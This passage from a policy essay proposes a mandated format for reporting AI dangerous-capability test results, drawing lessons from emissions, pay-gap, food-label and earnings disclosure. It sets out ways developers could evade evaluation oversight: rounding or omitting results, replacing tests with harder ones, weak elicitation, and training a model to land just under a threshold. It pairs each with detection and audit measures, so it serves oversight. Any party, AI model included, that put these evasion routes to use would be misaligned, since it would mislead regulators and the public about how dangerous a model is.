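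McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples show what readers can do with this much detail. Their fictional model averages 47.3%, and its best run scores 68.8%, supposedly because it answered seven more questions correctly. If this is the 48-question test they describe elsewhere, seven questions should add 14.6 points, not 21.5. The sample scoring gives longer questions more weight, so the figures could still be right if those seven had about nine steps each, compared with an average of six. A reader can notice the discrepancy without seeing any records, and can ask the developer about it.

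STREAM would not enable every forensic test. It has no rule on decimal places, and for an average over ten runs of a 200-question test, the GRIM test can't detect an invented figure unless the developer reports at least two decimal places. STREAM also doesn't require per-item results. Its criteria apply only to the evaluations that appear in a report, so a developer loses no points for leaving an evaluation out.

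Under some further criteria, a developer should state what evidence would prove its report's conclusions wrong, whether it registered those conditions in advance, and any notable disagreements about what the results mean. These disclosures would answer Mowshowitz's question about what result would have triggered Anthropic's threshold.

Disclosures can be precise without compromising security. In their sample of a dangerous biology question, McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps, but still report that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Developers can withhold other sensitive details without losing credit if an independent body vouches for those details.

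STREAM could become enforceable in California and New York through developers' own frameworks. Both states require these frameworks to cover how the developer incorporates recognised standards and industry best practices. If a large developer promised in its framework to follow STREAM, it could be fined for breaking that promise. California's law also encourages, but doesn't require, developers to match or exceed best practice in their transparency reports.

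### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two projects with similar names cover AI evaluations more generally. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short card for a model's results. For each test, the card lists the ability tested, the benchmark, the scoring method, the score and how the developer prompted the model. It also has space for risk assessments by outsiders.

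The sample cards give most scores to one decimal place, but they have no column for the number of questions or an uncertainty interval. A reader who sees "48.5" has to look up the benchmark to find the number of questions, which is impossible for a private test.

The cards do make some omissions obvious. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, has "N.A" in every field for safety evaluations. The card for OLMo 2, an American model, has a safety score of 80.6 but no scoring method, so readers can't tell exactly what the number measures.

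*Evaluation Cards*, the 2026 project by Reuel and colleagues, gathers existing results instead of asking developers to complete a new form. It shows which information is missing but doesn't assign grades or a pass mark. It also traces each score to a particular benchmark, subset and scoring method, which helps readers avoid comparing results that have the same name but were measured differently.

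Its audit found that, across 635 benchmarks, the median record contained only 10.7% of the information in the project's 28-field template. This figure measures how completely each benchmark is documented, not the quality of developers' model reports. The audit also found that developers leave out the basic settings, but that finding rests on only 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model and benchmark.

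Outsiders can seldom check results by comparing sources, since 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Different test settings could explain many of these gaps, but readers can't check without knowing the settings.

### The least detail each would permit

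None of these laws and standards requires the per-item file, the most detailed of the six levels. The table shows the least detailed report of the 97-of-200 result that each law or standard appears to allow.

| Law or standard | Coarsest report allowed |
| --- | --- |
| SB 53 | "Below the threshold", or possibly nothing on this test if a summary covers the wider assessment |
| RAISE Act | The same, unless the state adds requirements |
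| EU Code, public version | "Below the threshold", or nothing where publication isn't necessary |
| EU Code, AI Office's version | The developer's findings, with at least five sample answers |
| US commitments of 2026 | Nothing |
| STREAM | "97 of 200, 48.5%, 95% interval about 42 to 55%", but nothing if the report omits the test |
| EvalCards | "48.5%" |
| Evaluation Cards | Nothing, because the project sets no minimum |

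## Can a mandated format stop coarsening?

A mandated format specifies which results an organisation must report, and the units, precision and file type it must use. It can stop an AI developer from publishing a band or a verdict instead of a count, and make a missing result easier to notice, but it can't establish that the count is true or that the developer tried hard to find out what its model could do. Governments have imposed formats of varying strictness in other fields, and organisations have often exploited the choices the rules left open.

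### Choosing what to measure

The US government's voluntary greenhouse gas registry let electric utilities report successful projects and omit their company totals. It also let them choose the baseline for comparing their emissions. According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), this could be any year from 1987 to 1990, the average of those years, or a hypothetical figure.

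Suppose a utility emitted 95, 100, 104 and 98 units in those four years and emits 102 now. Its emissions are 2.75 units above the average but 2 below the 1989 level. If the utility estimates that it would have emitted 110 units without its efforts, it can report a reduction of 8. Requiring more decimal places would not have helped, because the problem was the choice of baseline.

Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the utilities' reports with their actual emissions. They could do this because utilities also had to file detailed fuel-use data with a different agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Actual emissions had risen for 323 of the 550 reports they analysed. Utilities that stayed out of the registry reduced their emissions over the same period, and joining it had no significant effect on how a firm's carbon intensity changed.

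After criticism, the Department of Energy revised the guidelines in 2006 to require company-wide figures. The revised rules also provided for a detailed certification statement and a department review of every report for completeness, consistency, arithmetic and plausibility. In a Federal Register notice (2025), the department proposed to drop the certification, the review and its encouragement of independent verification, while keeping the procedures for calculating emissions.

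A separate, compulsory programme gives better evidence of what a format can achieve. Since 2010, US power plants that emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year have had to report it in a standardised form that the public can easily compare. Plants of all sizes already had to report key environmental figures, but those figures were harder for the public to obtain. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) summarises a study of plants from 2004 to 2018, which found that emission rates fell by 7% at the covered plants and emissions fell by 11% at plants owned by companies in the S&P 500 share index. Since the plants were already reporting, much of this effect probably came from making the figures easier to find and compare.

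But companies that owned both large and small plants appeared to move production to the small ones, which were exempt from the new programme. Emission rates there rose by 25 to 56%, partly offsetting the improvement. The study recommends standardised reporting without a size threshold.

### Pay gaps of exactly zero

British employers with at least 250 staff must publish the mean and median gaps between men's and women's hourly pay, as a percentage of men's pay. They must also publish the same gaps for bonuses, the share of each sex that receives a bonus, and the proportions of men and women in each quarter of the pay scale. Outsiders can use these figures to run forensic tests almost immediately.

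*Some gender pay gap reporting “statistically improbable”* (Moss, 2017) describes a Financial Times investigation, which found that 16 of the 322 employers that had reported by December 2017 claimed mean and median gender pay gaps of exactly zero. One of them was the fashion company Hugo Boss, which had about 900 British staff. After the newspaper questioned its figures, the company reported a mean gap of 33% and a median gap of 77%. Some other employers had published bonus gaps above 100%, which would require women's bonuses to be negative. Neither check would have worked if employers could have written "broadly equal pay" instead of giving figures.

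The format exposed errors but did not prevent them. In the second year, nearly one in ten employers claimed a median gap of exactly zero, according to IBB Law's *Employers Warned Over Zero Pay Gap Claims*, and the equality regulator planned to ask several of them to explain. Some of those zeros were probably honest. If a restaurant chain pays most of its staff the same hourly rate, the median man and the median woman will earn the same. The government's guidance, *Making your calculations*, also lets employers round to whole percentages or to one decimal place, so a reported "0%" can be a gap of almost half a percentage point in either direction.

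Employers can also change what the figures measure. The Royal Statistical Society's *Better Data for Fairer Employment* points out that the median depends only on the people in the middle, so an employer can equalise their pay and still pay men more in every quarter of the scale. An employer could also raise its median for women by outsourcing many of its lowest-paid women. In the society's example, this raises the median woman's pay from 90p to £1 for every £1 the median man earns, while women's share of the lowest-paid quarter falls from 75% to 45%. Readers can spot this because the format requires both the median and the share of women in each quarter.

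The mandated format applies only to employers that have a duty to report. Lewis Silkin's *Gender pay gap reporting complete guide* (2026) explains that three companies in the same group with 200 employees each have no such duty, because the law counts each company's staff separately.

### When the rules require rounding

A mandated format can itself cause coarsening, as it does on American food labels. Manufacturers must list trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, as zero if a serving contains less than 0.5 grams, according to OFW Law's *Declaring Small Amounts of Nutrients and Dietary Ingredients on Nutrition Labels*. Someone who eats four servings with 0.4 grams each therefore consumes 1.6 grams, even though each label lists zero.

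In *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012*, Clapp, Curtis and colleagues (2014) examined 4,340 popular products. They found 391 that contained partially hydrogenated oil, the main source of industrial trans fat, and 330 of those were labeled as having 0 grams of trans fat. The true amounts could have ranged from a trace to almost half a gram. Clapp and colleagues could identify these products only because manufacturers also had to list the ingredients.

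The labels still did some good. The average trans fat content of processed foods fell by 49% between 2007 and 2011, according to a market analysis cited in *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*. But a manufacturer that had reached 0.4 grams could not improve its label by going lower.

Companies may also adjust recipes to suit the rounding. Wright, Beatty and Chouinard (2015), in *Do Firms “Misrepresent” Nutrients Based on Label Rounding Rules?*, compared the exact contents of 130 breakfast cereals with their labels. Fibre contents that rounded up to 1, 3 or 5 grams were more common than those that fell just short of rounding up, and 3 and 5 grams are associated with advertising a cereal as a "good" or "great" source of fibre. The sample is small, but the pattern resembles the missing fours in company earnings.

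In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Miller, Martin and Bahnson (2012) recommended changing the rounding rule for earnings per share. According to *The Spirit of Accounting*, an Accounting Today column by two of them, they recalculated nearly 330,000 profitable quarterly results and found that 53% had been rounded up, when about half should have been. They proposed reporting any result below one dollar to a tenth of a cent.

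At present, a company that nudges its earnings from 1.49 to 1.50 cents a share can publish 2 cents instead of 1. Under the proposal, it would publish 1.5 either way. A company with 1.449 cents could still raise its earnings slightly to publish 1.5 instead of 1.4. The proposal would therefore not remove the incentive, but it would reduce the gain from a cent to a tenth of a cent. Companies would also have to publish the digit that outsiders now have to calculate, so they could no longer hide it by rounding their income more heavily.

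### A format for AI evaluations

These cases suggest that a format should fix the unit and the precision, require several figures that constrain one another, and allow few exemptions. For dangerous capability evaluations, six requirements would cover the main forms of coarsening.

| Requirement | What it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answers and number of questions, for every run | Rounding, and averages with no stated denominator |
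| A percentage to one decimal place and a 95% interval from a fixed formula | Bands |
| The score and the threshold beside every verdict, with the date the developer set the threshold | Bare verdicts and unannounced changes to the threshold |
| A list of all evaluations planned or run, with a reason for each one dropped | Unnoticed omissions |
| Results on both the old and new versions when a test changes | Breaks between one model report and the next |
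| One downloadable file with the same field names for every developer | Results that outsiders can't easily collect |

The list of evaluations is the hardest requirement to write. Staff may run many small tests during development, and publishing them all would bury the important ones. A workable rule could cover every test in a named field, such as biology, that staff ran on a finished model or used in a decision about safeguards. The developer would publish the list before testing began and mark any later additions. Researchers likewise enter medical trials in a registry before they start, so others can notice if the results never appear.

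Developers would still need to retire tests. For each retired test, the list would give the last score, the date and the reason, such as "saturated, 198 of 200 on the previous model". Readers could then ask why a developer had retired a test on which its last model scored only 97.

The file should be easy to copy, since Russia's election commission obstructed analysts while leaving every figure on its website. A common file would also let outsiders combine results from many developers, which the caliper test and comparisons of averages require.

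The website that receives the files could automatically reject a score above 100% or a verdict that contradicts its own threshold. The Royal Statistical Society recommended "sanity checks" of this kind after one employer reported a pay gap of 121%, and repeated the request in its later *RSS response to consultation on the Equality (Race and Disability) Bill*. These checks would catch honest mistakes, but a rejection would also prompt anyone inventing figures to choose more plausible ones. The regulator should therefore keep a record of rejected files.

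Requiring counts weakens the GRIM test for a similar reason. The test catches impossible percentages, but if the format requires the number of correct answers, a developer can invent a result by entering 97. The format would strengthen tests that look for patterns across many results, but detecting a carefully invented result would require the underlying records.

### The 97-of-200 result

Here is how the developer from the earlier example might complete the public record for its biology test. Every detail except the 97 correct answers is invented.

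| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Test | Biology questions, version 2 |
| Added to the public list | 3 March, before testing |
| Questions in the test, scored, excluded | 200, 200, 0 |
| Correct answers | 97 |
| Score and 95% interval | 48.5% (41.6 to 55.4%) |
| Threshold | 100 correct answers, set on 3 March |
| Verdict | Below the threshold by 3 answers |
| Prompting methods tried | 3, with 84, 91 and 97 correct answers |
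| Attempts per question | 1 |
| Safeguards during the test | Switched off |
| Previous model on the same questions | 90 correct answers |
| Questions only the new model got right | 12 |
| Questions only the previous model got right | 5 |
| Withheld from the public | Questions, answers and the outcome of each question |

The developer may still conclude that its model is "below the threshold", but it can't hide how close the model came. It also has to report every prompting method it tried and base its verdict on the highest score. Otherwise, it could have published a score of 84 and truthfully described the model as well short of the threshold.

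The two rows that compare the models question by question give a reader most of what they would otherwise need from the per-item file. A reader can calculate from them that the new model leads by (12 − 5)/√(12 + 5), or about 1.7 standard errors, while the totals alone would suggest 0.7. The developer has not revealed the outcome of any particular question.

Expert ratings need different fields. The developer could give the rating scale, the number of experts and every rating, as Anthropic did in September 2026. These would replace the count and the interval, and the rest of the record would stay the same.

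### Keeping hazardous details from the public

The public record contains nothing that would help someone make a weapon. The hazardous material is mainly in the questions, the model's answers and the methods used to obtain them, all of which could go to an auditor or regulator. If a test's title is also sensitive, the public list could call it "Biology test 7" and still give its counts, while the regulator keeps a list of the real titles.

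The developer could also commit itself to the withheld file by publishing a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing one outcome in the file would change the string. An auditor who received the file months later could therefore confirm that the developer had not altered it since publishing the report. Adding random characters to the file before calculating the hash would stop outsiders from working out the contents by guessing. The hash would not show that the outcomes were correct.

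To check the reported score, the auditor has to mark some answers again. Suppose the model got 107 questions right and the developer marked ten of those as wrong to lower the score to 97. The EU's code of practice gives regulators at least five sample answers, but a random five would include at least one of those ten only 23% of the time. A random 40 would include at least one 90% of the time.

Smaller changes are harder to catch. If the true score was exactly 100, the developer would have needed to alter only three outcomes to report 97, and a sample of 40 would miss all three about half the time. When a score is this close to a threshold, the auditor should re-mark all 200 answers.

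### Harder questions and weaker effort

The most serious objection to a strict format is that developers would follow it but change the test. If a developer made the biology test harder, the same model might score 70 instead of 97. The lower score would be more reassuring, and every field in the record would still be accurate.

A developer that replaces a test with a harder one could be required to report one model's scores on both. If the model scored 97 on the old test and 70 on the new one, readers would see that a threshold of 100 had become much harder to reach, and the developer would have to lower the threshold or explain why it had not. This protection works only when a new test replaces an old one. A developer could still choose a very difficult test for a field in which it had never published results.

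Weak effort is harder to deal with. Drawing out what a model can do, which researchers call "elicitation", can involve improving the prompts, providing software tools or allowing several attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a planning task in 30% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five tries 83% of the time. A developer could therefore accurately report a success rate of 30% or 83%, depending on whether it allows one attempt or five.

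A format can require evaluators to report the number of attempts, the tools and the prompting methods, and a regulator can set a minimum for each, but skill is hard to specify. An expert may spend a month finding the prompt that works, while a less motivated colleague tries three obvious ones and stops. Both could fill in the record honestly, even though the colleague would not have found out what the model could do.

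Developers could also move dangerous capabilities to a model the format doesn't cover, as utilities appeared to move production to smaller plants. A rule that applied only above a certain amount of training compute might give a developer reason to build a specialised biology model just below that threshold. The threshold spares small developers, who have fewer resources for paperwork, but a rule based on a model's purpose as well as its size would leave a smaller gap.

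Thresholds on the results themselves cause another kind of shift. Chile requires warning labels on foods that exceed set limits, and Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies*, found that products bunched at those limits. Consumers still reduced their sugar intake by 9%, partly because manufacturers had changed their recipes. An AI developer might similarly train a model until it scored 99 on the biology test. The public would benefit if the training removed dangerous knowledge in general, but if it affected only the tested topics, the model would be nearly as dangerous as before. Exact scores would let outsiders notice the bunching, but they would need new questions to tell which kind of training had caused it.

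### Outdated formats, false precision and leaked questions

A reporting format can stay in use after it stops being useful. The greenhouse gas registry used its original guidelines for data from 1994 to 2005, even though the president called for reforms in 2002, according to the Department of Energy's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program*. AI evaluations change much faster than those guidelines did.

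The proposed format avoids some of this by specifying the fields but letting developers choose the tests. Counts of correct answers are a poor fit for some evaluations, such as a long exercise in which a model works with a team of scientists. For those, the format could require a short list of outcomes chosen before the exercise begins, such as how many teams finished and how independent graders scored their work. A regulator could revise the fields every year without going back to the legislature.

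Exact figures can also suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. In their column on earnings, Miller and Bahnson doubt that earnings per share are accurate even to the nearest dollar, but they want companies to report them to a tenth of a cent because that would remove a reason to cheat. Similarly, the decimal in "48.5%" helps outsiders check the figure, and the interval beside it shows the uncertainty.

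Very small tests need a clearer warning. The Royal Statistical Society wanted the government to flag employers with fewer than 100 women or fewer than 100 men, because chance alone can give them a large pay gap. A mandated format for AI test results could require a similar flag on tests with fewer than 100 questions. At a score near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 17 points in each direction for a 33-question test, compared with about 7 for a 200-question test.

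The risk of spoiling a test is a good reason to keep its questions private, but the public record doesn't need them. Even a file that identified questions only by number would carry some risk, since a developer that knew the test could see which topics other models did poorly on. Giving the file to an auditor and publishing only the comparison counts would avoid most of that risk.

### Penalties and inspections

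A developer may still refuse to comply if hiding a result is worth more than the expected fine. In a 2006 draft of their paper on greenwash, Lyon and Maxwell argued that mandatory disclosure rules could work better than audits by activists, but that the necessary penalties might be "so large as to be politically unpalatable". For that case, they suggested combining the rules with activists' audits and environmental management systems, which help firms learn their own results.

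Their model shows why the penalties might be so large. In the earlier example, the firm with a good reputation has two activities that each succeed 80% of the time, with a success worth 1 and a failure worth 0. If firms generally obeyed a rule to disclose everything they knew, investors would assume that a firm silent about an activity hadn't learned the outcome, and would value that activity at 0.8. Hiding a failure would therefore gain the firm 0.8.

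The expected penalty must at least match that gain. If the regulator can prove concealment only 5% of the time, the fine has to be 16, which is ten times the combined initial value of both activities. If it can prove concealment half the time, a fine of 1.6 is enough.

A good format makes violations easier to prove. The activists in the original model can't punish silence, but if a developer has publicly listed a biology test, or the law requires it to run one, a blank field is a violation whether or not the developer knows the score. It is still hard to prove that a developer is withholding results from tests it ran secretly and left off the list.

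If concealing a near miss spared a developer a $50 million delay, and the chance of being caught was 5%, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter concealment. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not be enough even if detection were certain, though the risk of damage to the developer's reputation might be. Raising the chance of detection through inspections would probably be easier politically than raising fines a thousandfold.

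Inspectors must have access to the computer logs of the tests a developer ran, because a false list of evaluations can look complete. They could compare the logs with the public list and ask about any test that appears only in the logs. A developer could still run tests on undisclosed machines, so staff would also need a safe way to report such tests.

Who chooses the inspector matters too. In Miller and Bahnson's data, the five largest accounting firms audited 68% of all the companies but only 17% of those with the most improbable histories of rounding up. Smaller companies may have used smaller auditors and had more reason to round, so the figures don't prove that companies shopped for lenient auditors. They are still a reason to let a regulator assign, or at least approve, AI developers' inspectors.

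Finally, inspectors need access to the model itself, with its safeguards switched off and enough time to try their own prompts. The developer's published score of 97 out of 200 could be accurate for its own test even if inspectors got 112 correct answers on the same questions. Only the inspectors' test would show that the model could cross the threshold.
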